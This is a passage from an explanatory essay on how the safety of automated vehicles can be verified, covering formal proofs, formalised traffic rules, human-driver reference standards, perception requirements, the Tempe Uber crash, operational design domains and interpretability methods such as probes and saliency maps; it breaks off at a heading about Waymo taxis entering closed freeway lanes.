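If these contracts are suitable, a proof can show that together they keep the car far enough from the one in front. The maker can support each contract in a different way. It can prove the control system's contract, because that component is ordinary code and the proof doesn't depend on the surroundings, and it can test the brakes separately.

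Perception is harder to verify because of the camera, but part of it can be proved. The system takes the median of the camera, radar and laser estimates of distance. Suppose the vehicle ahead is wide enough and the air is clear, so that the radar and laser are both within 1 metre of the true distance. The median is then either one of their estimates or a camera estimate that lies between them, so it is also within 1 metre, however badly the camera performs.

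The maker can then run all its perception tests on rain, snow and narrow vehicles. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of cases meet both manufacturers' conditions and the maker can run 3,000 simulations. If it tests perception across all cases and finds no errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that perception fails in no more than about 1 case in 1,000. If it runs all 3,000 on the difficult 20% and finds no errors, it can make the same claim about those cases. Since the proof covers the rest, the limit across all cases is then about 1 in 5,000.

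In case studies on a simplified version of this braking system and on a drone, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees than by testing each whole system with the same amount of computation. The tool also generates an assurance case that records which evidence supports which guarantee, so if the radar's manufacturer withdrew its guarantee, the maker could see which claims depended on it.

This approach also partly answers the objection that every retrained network needs a new proof. The proof about the median assumes nothing about the camera's accuracy, so it still holds after any change to the camera's network. The maker has to repeat only the tests in difficult conditions, where the camera matters.

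The result still depends on assumptions that the tool can't check. The manufacturers' guarantees have to be true, the simulator has to be realistic, and 80% of cases have to meet both conditions. In a place where only 60% do, the same tests would support a limit of about 1 in 2,500. The guarantees also cover only runs of finite length.

The approach works best when engineers can divide a system into parts with clear jobs. Some newer driving systems use a single network for everything from perception to decisions, which leaves no separate distance estimate to write a contract for. In a paper dated 2 October 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked the group that drafted the UN rules to consider whether such systems need separate requirements. The paper mentions limited visibility into how they make decisions, difficulty in reproducing their behaviour, and difficulty in finding the cause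 of an accident. A manufacturer can still write a safety case for such a car, but its claims about driving would have to rely much more on tests of the whole vehicle.

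## Can the desired behaviour be specified?

A verifier can prove only properties that someone has written down, and a tester must define failure before counting failures. A crash is easy to classify as a failure, but it is harder to decide whether a car has failed when it brakes sharply for a plastic bag or edges into a junction before the other driver has clearly given way. Engineers and legislators have tried to define good behaviour using formulas, comparisons with a good human driver, and labelled examples.

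### A formula for following distance

Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving technology, have expressed part of the law mathematically. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. A car surrounded by traffic can't stop other drivers from hitting it, so RSS is meant to ensure only that the car never causes a crash.

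For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to $a$, and afterwards it brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The formula is the rear car's stopping distance under the brake-only backup controller, minus the distance the front car covers while stopping.

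Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². The minimum distance is

$$10 + 0.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

If the rear braking is 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls to 38.5 and the minimum falls to 24 metres, so this one assumption about the brakes changes the minimum by 19 metres.

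The minimum distance also depends on how hard the front car might brake. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the minimum would be 68 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme caution would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads if necessary.

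Their proof that the car never hits the one in front works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes too small, it responds within $\rho$ and brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, so no collision can happen between one safe moment and the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that no collisions occur along the lane. But the guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$, and no theorem can show that 8 m/s² is the right braking rate for a reasonable driver to allow for.

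### Traffic rules that conflict

Many traffic rules are about the order and timing of events. Temporal logic can express these by adding operators such as $G$, "at every moment from now on", and $F_{[0,3]}$, "at some moment in the next three seconds". For example, a rule for when another car cuts in might be

$$G\big(\text{cut-in} \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}\,(d \ge d_{\min})\big)$$

The rule requires the example car to restore a safe distance within three seconds of any cut-in. A program can check a recording of a drive against the rule and find any moment when the car broke it.

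Legal language is often less precise. To formalise a rule against braking hard without good reason, an engineer needs a list of good reasons. A child running into the road belongs on it and a plastic bag probably doesn't, but there will always be cases she hasn't considered. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) identifies another difficulty. RSS forbids aggressive driving and permits assertive driving, but its equations don't express obligation and permission in a logic that supports reasoning about them. The paper offers a version of RSS in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission.

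Rules can also conflict, as when a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a solid double line. If the specification requires the car to follow every rule, every available action violates it, and the car has no basis for choosing between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a solution used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. The violation of a speed limit might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. For a collision with a person, the violation could be the kinetic energy transferred to that person's body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible.

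A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. In one of the paper's examples, an obstacle is in the car's lane, and the car has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

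The rule against being blocked has the highest priority and the rule about path length has the lowest. Path a is therefore the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. This rulebook doesn't say whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping clear of the obstacle, so it doesn't determine whether b is better than c. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because regulators can set the important priorities and leave the rest to developers.

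A strict ranking can have strange results, because any difference under a higher rule outweighs every difference under a lower one. Another of the paper's rulebooks prioritises avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Applied literally, the same ranking would make the car avoid scraping a parked van even if that meant a violent crash caused by someone else. Developers can give two rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum, but then they have to choose the weights. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulators to set the priorities after public discussion.

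### A careful and competent driver

Legislators have mostly preferred a human standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

The UN rules refer to a "competent and careful human driver", according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January draft also requires the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk. Both standards are stricter than a comparison with the average driver, so a crash rate below the human average doesn't establish that a car meets either.

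British courts already apply almost the same standard case by case. Careless driving is driving that falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and a court decides whether it did after hearing what happened. A developer can't ask a court about millions of situations before release, so she needs a computer model of such a driver.

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes such a model as guidance. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². Suppose the other car is travelling 10 m/s slower. Ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 6.6 metres while it slows to the other car's speed. The model driver would therefore avoid a crash if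 the other car cut in 25 metres ahead, but not if it cut in 15 metres ahead, so a system that crashed at 25 metres would fall below the standard.

Waymo uses a more detailed model of a human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). The modelled driver's response time depends on how quickly the situation contradicts what the driver expected, so the driver responds later to a car that brakes gently than to one that brakes hard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (Scanlon et al., 2022) compares this model with Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal crashes. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. The sample was small, and Waymo ran the study and developed both the software and the model.

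These models allow case-by-case checks, but only of how a car responds once a conflict has begun. A careful driver also slows down near a school before any child appears, and understands a police officer's hand signals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a British proposal that allows more than one approach, including reference drivers and standards based on behaviour. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the concept and account for national differences. Two companies could therefore judge the same incident differently.

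A human standard can also be quite low. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) explains that EU rules allow a human train driver to serve as the reference for approving a driverless train. It cites accident data from one European region, which suggest that drivers can avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% across all conditions. The paper also presents 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers, who sounded a simulated train's horn when they saw a coloured cube. An authority could use these to set a target reaction time, but not yet a target for missed obstacles, because the cleaned data don't show how many cubes the drivers missed.

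### What a detector has to do

The following-distance formula and the driver models require the positions of other road users as inputs. There is no such formula for "detect every pedestrian", and no system could meet that requirement literally, because some pedestrians are behind walls.

Engineers can make the requirement more precise by working backwards from a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software keeps tracking the vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. The detector can therefore miss the vehicle in some images, but not in 14 consecutive ones. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) applies a similar idea to aircraft. It reduces a detection system to three numbers, two for how the probability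 of detection falls with distance and one for the width of the camera's view. Engineers can then search for values that keep the aircraft safe.

The distance at which a detector is reliable can also limit the car's speed. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measures the farthest distance at which a detector meets a chosen level of reliability, and finds that this distance tends to shrink as visibility worsens. If the example car needs 43 metres to follow safely but its detector is reliable only up to 30 metres in fog, the car has to slow down.

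These requirements state how often or at what distance a detector must be right, but someone still has to decide what counts as right. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human vision as the reference in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

To find out which changes people tolerate, the researchers altered photographs with eight effects, including frost, blur and noise. They used a formula to score each altered image from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (complete loss of visual information). About 2,000 people viewed the images for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one showed a car. The researchers then found the score at which people's accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The resulting requirement is that a network must be at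 least as accurate on images with frost scores up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so a developer can check it on unlabelled images.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.5% to 99.1% with added noise. The largest drop was from 99.4% to 91.3%, for another network on images with altered contrast. But the test was strict, because a network passed only if the evidence ruled out any drop. A network whose true accuracy was the same on the original and altered images would still fail about 95% of the time. Allowing a small drop, such as half a percentage point, would make the requirement more useful.

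The accuracy requirement is also relative. A network that was right on a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones would pass, so developers need a separate minimum for accuracy. The human limits apply only to images similar to those in the experiment. The frost limit was 0.61 for the small pictures in CIFAR-10, so a developer who switches to a very different camera may need to repeat the experiment with people. A fifth of a second is also much less time than a driver usually has to watch someone at the roadside.

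*DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso et al., 2023) extended the method to networks that locate objects as well as name them. Two networks for detecting people had the same average precision, 0.39, but on a scale from 0 to 1, one scored 0.77 for the location requirement and 0.84 for the naming requirement, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. A car that brakes for any solid object might be safer with the second network, which average precision alone would not have shown.

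*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared neural networks with 7,718 people on 14 types of image corruption. No network matched people across the whole range from the original image to complete distortion, and the gap was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested. The robustness score covers only pixel-level changes such as blur and noise, so it can't set a limit for a pedestrian seen from an unusual angle.

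### Training data as the specification

Developers of learned components usually rely on labelled examples instead of a written specification. The best argument for this is that people find it hard to define a pedestrian, even though they recognise one easily. A large set of photographs can include people in wheelchairs, children in costumes and workers carrying ladders, whom a written definition might miss.

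Examples don't determine the right answer for a new image. Someone has to label that image too, so the network's answer is ultimately checked against the labellers' judgement. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) points out that current standards such as ISO 21448 require datasets to approximate the real world well but give no practical guidance on how to collect them. The UN rules at least prevent the specification from changing unnoticed after approval, because, according to Bennett Jones, they don't allow systems that modify themselves by learning in real time.

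Labels also leave out much of what matters for safety. One railway dataset that Sahu and Carlan use labels all people "human". This doesn't distinguish a passenger waiting on a platform from a worker about to step onto the track, although a train might need to respond very differently to them. The list of categories matters too. A person pushing a bicycle could reasonably be labelled as a pedestrian, a cyclist or two separate objects, and software that predicts movement from the category might predict a different direction for each choice.

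### The semantic gap and the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, far enough to stop.

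The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement and predicted her path afresh. It didn't detect that she was crossing the road. According to the NTSB, the system wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second. Uber had included this delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms.

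The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors detected an object in time.

In *Mind the Gaps* (2020), Simon Burton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues call the difference between intended and specified behaviour a "semantic gap". They trace such gaps to the complexity of the surroundings and of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Uber's engineers presumably intended the car to avoid people wherever they crossed, but the design didn't account for people crossing away from crosswalks. A human driver doesn't need a written rule for this, because she can use her judgement when the rules are incomplete.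 Verifying a system against its specification can't reveal a semantic gap, because the system may meet every requirement and still be unsafe.

Supporters of formal specification can reply that the missing rule is easy to add. It also wouldn't have to depend on crosswalks or on recognising a pedestrian, since the car could assume that any person-sized object might move into its path at walking speed. This would probably have helped in Tempe, but it would make the car very cautious. A car travelling at 50 km/h that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² takes about 2.8 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 4 metres in that time, so the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on a nearby pavement. To avoid this, its designers have to make assumptions about which people will stay on the pavement, and some of those assumptions will be wrong.

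### Evidence that would settle the question

To measure how far the desired behaviour can be specified, researchers could compare written rules with human judgement. They would need recordings from streets that the people who wrote the rules had never seen. The recordings should include plenty of near misses, because almost any set of rules would look good on ordinary driving. A panel of experienced drivers would judge the manoeuvres in each recording without knowing which ones broke the rules. The researchers would then count the acceptable manoeuvres that broke the rules and the unacceptable ones that complied with them.

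If the panel and the rules agreed on all of 3,000 independent recordings, the researchers could claim with 95% confidence that the two disagree in no more than about one in 1,000 similar cases. The trend across cities would be even more informative. If each new city revealed fewer missing rules than the last, the desired behaviour could probably be specified well enough for cities like these. If the number stayed the same, the critics would have a strong case. And if the panel members often disagreed with one another, better logic wouldn't help, because people wouldn't have settled what they wanted.

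Crash investigators could provide similar evidence by checking whether the system was complying with its written specification at the time. A violation would point to a fault in the system. If the system complied fully but the car still had a crash it should have avoided, that would reveal a semantic gap. Manufacturers would have to give investigators specifications detailed enough to check. For perception, it would be most useful to know whether detectors that meet a human-based requirement miss fewer people on real roads. Hu and colleagues used still photographs in their experiments, so they did not test this.

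## Does the network work within the domain its designers wrote down?

Engineers write an ODD in terms that people use, such as fog, dusk and distributor roads, but a camera network receives only arrays of numbers. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that the network therefore has its own operating domain, which may not match the written one. They warn that engineers who rely too heavily on the written domain to plan their tests will miss hazards and become falsely confident.

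### Good coverage and false confidence

For most physical components, a written domain works well. A thermometer shows when a motor is outside the temperature range it was built for. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers did, and can step in. Ryan and McDermid point out that a learned component has neither advantage. In their example, YOLO v5, a widely used object detector, labelled street art on a building as a bus. Street art isn't a harsh condition like fog, and few people would think to exclude it from an ODD.

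Suppose the example car's detector misses half of the pedestrians who stand in front of a mural and none of the others. Murals are behind 2% of pedestrians, whatever the light or weather. A tester who sorts her results by the conditions in the written ODD would find this:

| Condition (invented figures) | Pedestrians in the tests | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
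| Dry, dusk | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| Wet, day | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| Wet, dusk | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Her tests cover every combination, and the detector seems equally good in all of them. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely. But a car driving towards a person in front of a mural has a 50% chance of failing to detect that person, and it may keep failing in image after image because the mural stays in view.

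The tester could add murals to the ODD if she knew about them. But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly use learned models because nobody can fully specify the domain. This problem remains even when the learned model has its own ODD, as in Kaakai and colleagues' work on aircraft, because engineers still write that ODD in human-defined quantities such as altitude.

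Ryan and McDermid propose using the written domain to design the network, then examining the finished network to find where it works. Engineers would include the gaps in the safety analysis and retrain only if a gap was dangerous enough and the rest of the system couldn't handle it better. A radar might be enough to handle the mural. Monitors would check for the network's actual gaps, which may not include the fog and rain that people find difficult. Retraining can move the gaps, so engineers would have to check for them again after each update.

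Ryan and McDermid make the proposal in a short position paper without an experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible it is. One substantial difficulty they identify is translating a network's internal model into terms a safety engineer can use.

### Searching for failures from outside

An engineer can look for the boundary without examining the network's internals. She runs the system in many simulated situations, records where it fails, and has a program learn a readable condition that predicts the failures. Hazem Torfah and colleagues developed a method of this kind. Cluitmans (2025) restates their definitions and tests a variation of the method in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*.

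In these definitions, the ODD is a set of sensor readings. Let $\tau$ be everything that has happened in a drive so far, $\text{obs}(\tau)$ the readings it produces, and $\varphi$ the set of drives that meet the specification. A sequence of readings $\sigma$ is inside the ODD if

$$\text{for every } \tau \text{ with } \text{obs}(\tau) = \sigma \text{ and every continuation } \tau' \text{ of } d \text{ steps}, \quad \tau\tau' \in \varphi$$

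In other words, every drive that could have produced these readings must stay safe for another $d$ steps. The engineer can't list all such drives, so she approximates the set in stages:

1. She chooses the specification (such as "no collisions"), the prediction horizon $d$ and the readings that the monitor may use. A real car has to be able to measure them, so exact positions known only to the simulator don't qualify.
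2. She describes a range of situations in Scenic, a language for generating random scenes, and simulates them.
3. She labels each stretch of readings by whether a violation followed.
4. She trains a decision tree on the labelled readings. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the road is wet and whether the sun is below 12 degrees.
5. She runs new simulations and looks for counterexamples, which are violations that the tree failed to predict and alarms that no violation followed.
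6. She adds the counterexamples to the training data and trains the tree again.

Cluitmans tried this on three scenarios of increasing complexity, in which a simulated car had to avoid a parked one and braked when the monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenarios, the trees kept collisions very rare and the alarm rate stable. In more complex ones, they overfitted, and alarms became very frequent compared with collisions. This bachelor's thesis simulated only two cars, so it is only weak evidence about camera networks in traffic. But overfitting is a serious problem here, because a tree fitted to quirks of the simulation doesn't describe the network's boundary.

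The choice of readings matters even more. If the monitor for the mural-blind detector receives only light and rainfall readings, it cannot separate the misses from the successes, because the miss rate is 1% at every level of light and rainfall. Under the strict definition, the car would have no ODD, since a mural could appear in any light or weather. *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) uses a less strict rule. It weights the risk of each possible course of events by the probability of that course and by how likely that course is to produce the readings, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Here the risk would be about the same in all light and weather, so the monitor would have to accept or reject nearly everything.

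If the engineer adds a measure of how patterned the background is, the tree should find the mural problem quickly. Searching from outside can therefore show which of the chosen attributes matter and what their limits are, but it can't easily suggest one that nobody measured or varied in the simulator.

### What a probe shows

Another approach is to look at the numbers inside the network. For each image, a layer of the network produces a list of activations $z$. To find out whether this list encodes wet roads, a researcher collects images, labels each as wet or dry, and trains a simple classifier on the activations. This classifier is called a probe. A linear probe answers "wet" when

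$$v \cdot z + b > 0$$

where training sets the direction $v$ and the number $b$. If the probe is accurate on new images, the activations contain information about wetness.

If a probe can read a condition, such as a wet road, from a layer's activations, that doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first, $z_1$, responds to upright shapes and the second, $z_2$, to wet roads, and the network's score for "pedestrian" is $3z_1$. A probe can read wetness perfectly from $z_2$, but changing $z_2$ has no effect on the score. If a linear probe fails to read wetness, the network may still encode it in a form that the probe can't read.

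To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to check how its output responds to that concept. The TCAV method finds a direction $v$ in the same way as a probe, then calculates the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class's score. In the toy network, the step changes only $z_2$, so TCAV would correctly find that wetness doesn't affect the pedestrian score.

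Both methods need someone to name the concept and usually to label examples of it, so a researcher who never thinks of murals won't train a probe for them.

### Checking properties stated in words

Vision-language models, which train on images and their captions, can reduce the labelling needed. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses one, CLIP, to check statements about an image classifier, such as "if the classifier answers 'truck', then wheels are more strongly present than ears".

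CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors of 512 numbers. Its training makes a picture's vector point in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector. To get a direction $q$ for "metallic", the researchers averaged the vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". The classifier they studied, a ResNet18, has its own vector of 512 activations $z$, so they fitted a linear map that turns $z$ into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same picture, $Mz + d$. They measured a concept's strength as the cosine of the angle between $Mz + d$ and $q$.

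For the truck property, the solver has to compare two cosines. Both contain the length of $Mz + d$, which cancels and leaves

$$\frac{(Mz + d) \cdot q_{\text{wheels}}}{\lVert q_{\text{wheels}} \rVert} > \frac{(Mz + d) \cdot q_{\text{ears}}}{\lVert q_{\text{ears}} \rVert}$$

This inequality and the classifier's last layer are both linear in $z$, so a solver can check each property within seconds. The proof starts from the activations rather than the pixels, which avoids analysing the whole network, a much harder problem.

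The team drew up 522 such properties from a dataset of 26,000 images in ten classes, in which people had marked 18 attributes. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 properties. On the test images, the properties for trucks mostly held, except for those involving text.

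Proving the properties for a whole region was much harder. Mangal and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation across a set of images and defined the region as a box containing every combination of values within these limits. The box includes many combinations that no image produces. They found many violations, often because of these combinations, and fewer when they used smaller boxes. Of 21 small boxes for trucks and cars, three had no violations of any property, but each of those three contained only a single point. They compare the result to local robustness proofs, which also hold only in small regions.

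The proofs also depend on both CLIP and the map being right. In one case, the ResNet18 labelled a plane as a ship and CLIP labelled it correctly, but applying CLIP's labels to the ResNet18's mapped activations also gave "ship". The map had carried over the classifier's mistake, which is useful to someone studying the classifier. But a violated property could be due to the classifier, the map or CLIP. And a proof that wheels are stronger than ears whenever the classifier answers "truck" doesn't show that the classifier used the wheels to decide.

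Mangal and colleagues suggest checking the properties while the system is running, which avoids the boxes because each check applies only to the current image. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) explores this use. In the example car, a check could raise an alarm if the detector reports no pedestrian while the concept "person" is strong. But the check would use the detector's own activations, so if the mural had already obscured the person in them, the check would miss her too.

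### Labelling the features

The engineer has to choose the concepts before using probes or written properties. Other methods start from the network's features, and the engineer then tries to find out what each one responds to.

One difficulty is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as wheels and faces. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations $z$ as a combination of many features $f$, only a few of which are active for any one image. Training minimises

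$$\lVert z - Wf \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad f = \max(0,\, Vz + b)$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing $z$, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable thing, although the formula does not require this.

Someone still has to label thousands of features. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates the labelling with a foundation model, a large model trained on very varied data. SemanticLens links each neuron to examples from the data and uses the foundation model to represent the neuron as a vector. Engineers can then search for neurons that respond to a concept, trace them to training images and see how they contribute to predictions.

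An engineer who searched the example car's detector for "mural" might find a feature that lowers the pedestrian score. She could also go through all the features that affect this score and notice one for murals without having thought of them first, which is an advantage over a probe. SemanticLens can also compare the concepts in two versions of a network, which could help with Ryan and McDermid's problem that retraining moves the gaps.

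The labels need checking, because they depend on the examples and on the foundation model. If every mural in the collection has a bicycle leaning against it, the label might be "bicycle" instead of "mural". To confirm that a feature such as a mural matters, the engineer would still have to test the detector on new images with and without it and count the misses.

### When explanations mislead

Explanation methods have had some success at finding false cues. Researchers used one of them, LIME, to show that a network relied on snow in the background to recognise wolves, much like the bear and dog classifier. But they could see the snow in the pictures, and an engineer checking a new network may not know what to look for.

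Saliency maps are a common kind of explanation that marks the pixels that most affect an output. The simplest version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and trained other networks on random labels. A map that explained what the network had learned should have changed a great deal. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the higher layers were random. These methods mostly trace image edges, so their maps can look sensible whatever the network does.

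*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) then tested whether explanations reveal a false cue that the user doesn't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that networks would learn to rely on it. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. A network counted as defective if adding the cue to images of other classes made the network choose the class paired with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

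The researchers scored how similar the saliency maps were on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and above 0.75 highly similar. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
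| Normal network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Normal and defective networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network ignored it (second row). Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag and also gave the most false alarms, as expected of a method that traces edges.

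The third row covers an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps were close to highly similar, so she would have little reason for suspicion. The other three methods gave only weakly similar maps, but she couldn't see that difference without a normal version of her network to compare. A map of an untagged image also can't highlight the tag, because the tag isn't in the image.

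TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms. It was poor at detecting reliance on the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not tell the defective networks from the normal ones.

In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4. Among people who had not heard about possible false cues, each kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Only people who had heard about the cues and used TCAV had a median of 2.

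A response from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), offers a way to compare all types of explanation method on cues that the user doesn't know about, and concludes more optimistically that some of them may be effective. Feature labelling could also help, because a feature for hospital tags would appear in the list of a network's labelled features even if the engineer only opened untagged images. Researchers could repeat the 2022 study with such a list to test whether she would notice that feature among thousands of others.

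### Is behaviour enough?

An engineer could reasonably conclude that she doesn't need to examine the network's internal representation. A driving examiner judges candidates by how they drive. Similarly, the trial of the retinal screening system IDx-DR measured whether its answers were right, and the proof about the median of three distance sensors holds regardless of how the camera's network works. Explanations can also distract from whether the network's outputs are right, because a strange internal feature does harm only if it leads to a wrong output.

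The driving examiner can pass someone after a short drive because she knows a lot about people in general, including that someone who notices pedestrians in front of plain walls will also notice them in front of murals. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a new network, so the analogy is weaker than it seems. The other two examples are stronger, but IDx-DR works with one model of camera in clinics, and the median proof applies only if two other sensors are accurate. For a single camera on a city street, behavioural evidence has to come from tests, and someone has to decide what to vary in them.

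Ryan and McDermid could agree with most of this, since an engineer can examine a network from outside. The remaining dispute is whether the conditions people write down are enough to predict a network's failures, which researchers could measure. They could collect a deployed detector's failures inside its written ODD and train two predictors on them, one using only the written attributes and the other using the detector's activations. They would then test both on streets that were not in the training data.

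For the mural-blind detector, the first predictor could at best give every pedestrian a 1% chance of being missed. If the activations encode murals, the second might give pedestrians in front of murals a chance close to 50%. If the second predictor did much better for many real networks, Ryan and McDermid would be right that the boundary is not where the designers drew it. If the two did equally well, the written domain would be a good enough description. If both did badly, interrogation would have failed too, and safety would have to depend on independent sensors and backups.

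This would show whether the activations contain useful warnings, but not whether engineers can find the problem in time. To test that, researchers could plant faults in some networks and give two teams equal time to find them. One team would have only tests and simulations, while the other could also use feature labels and probes. If the second team found more faults without flagging more sound networks as faulty, reading the representation would be worth the effort. Researchers could repeat the experiment after retraining the networks. If changes in the internal features showed which conditions had become more dangerous, a fleet operator could test those first instead of repeating every test for each update.

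## Does the boundary hold in service? Driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis have an excellent crash record, and California approved their ODD. But in 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and one drove into a flood. When a car ends up somewhere it shouldn't be, the ODD may not have excluded a dangerous condition, or the software may not have recognised it. The software may also have recognised the condition but chosen the wrong behaviour, or responded badly once the car had left its domain. Waymo's recall filings are detailed enough to tell some of these failures apart.

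### Closed freeway lanes

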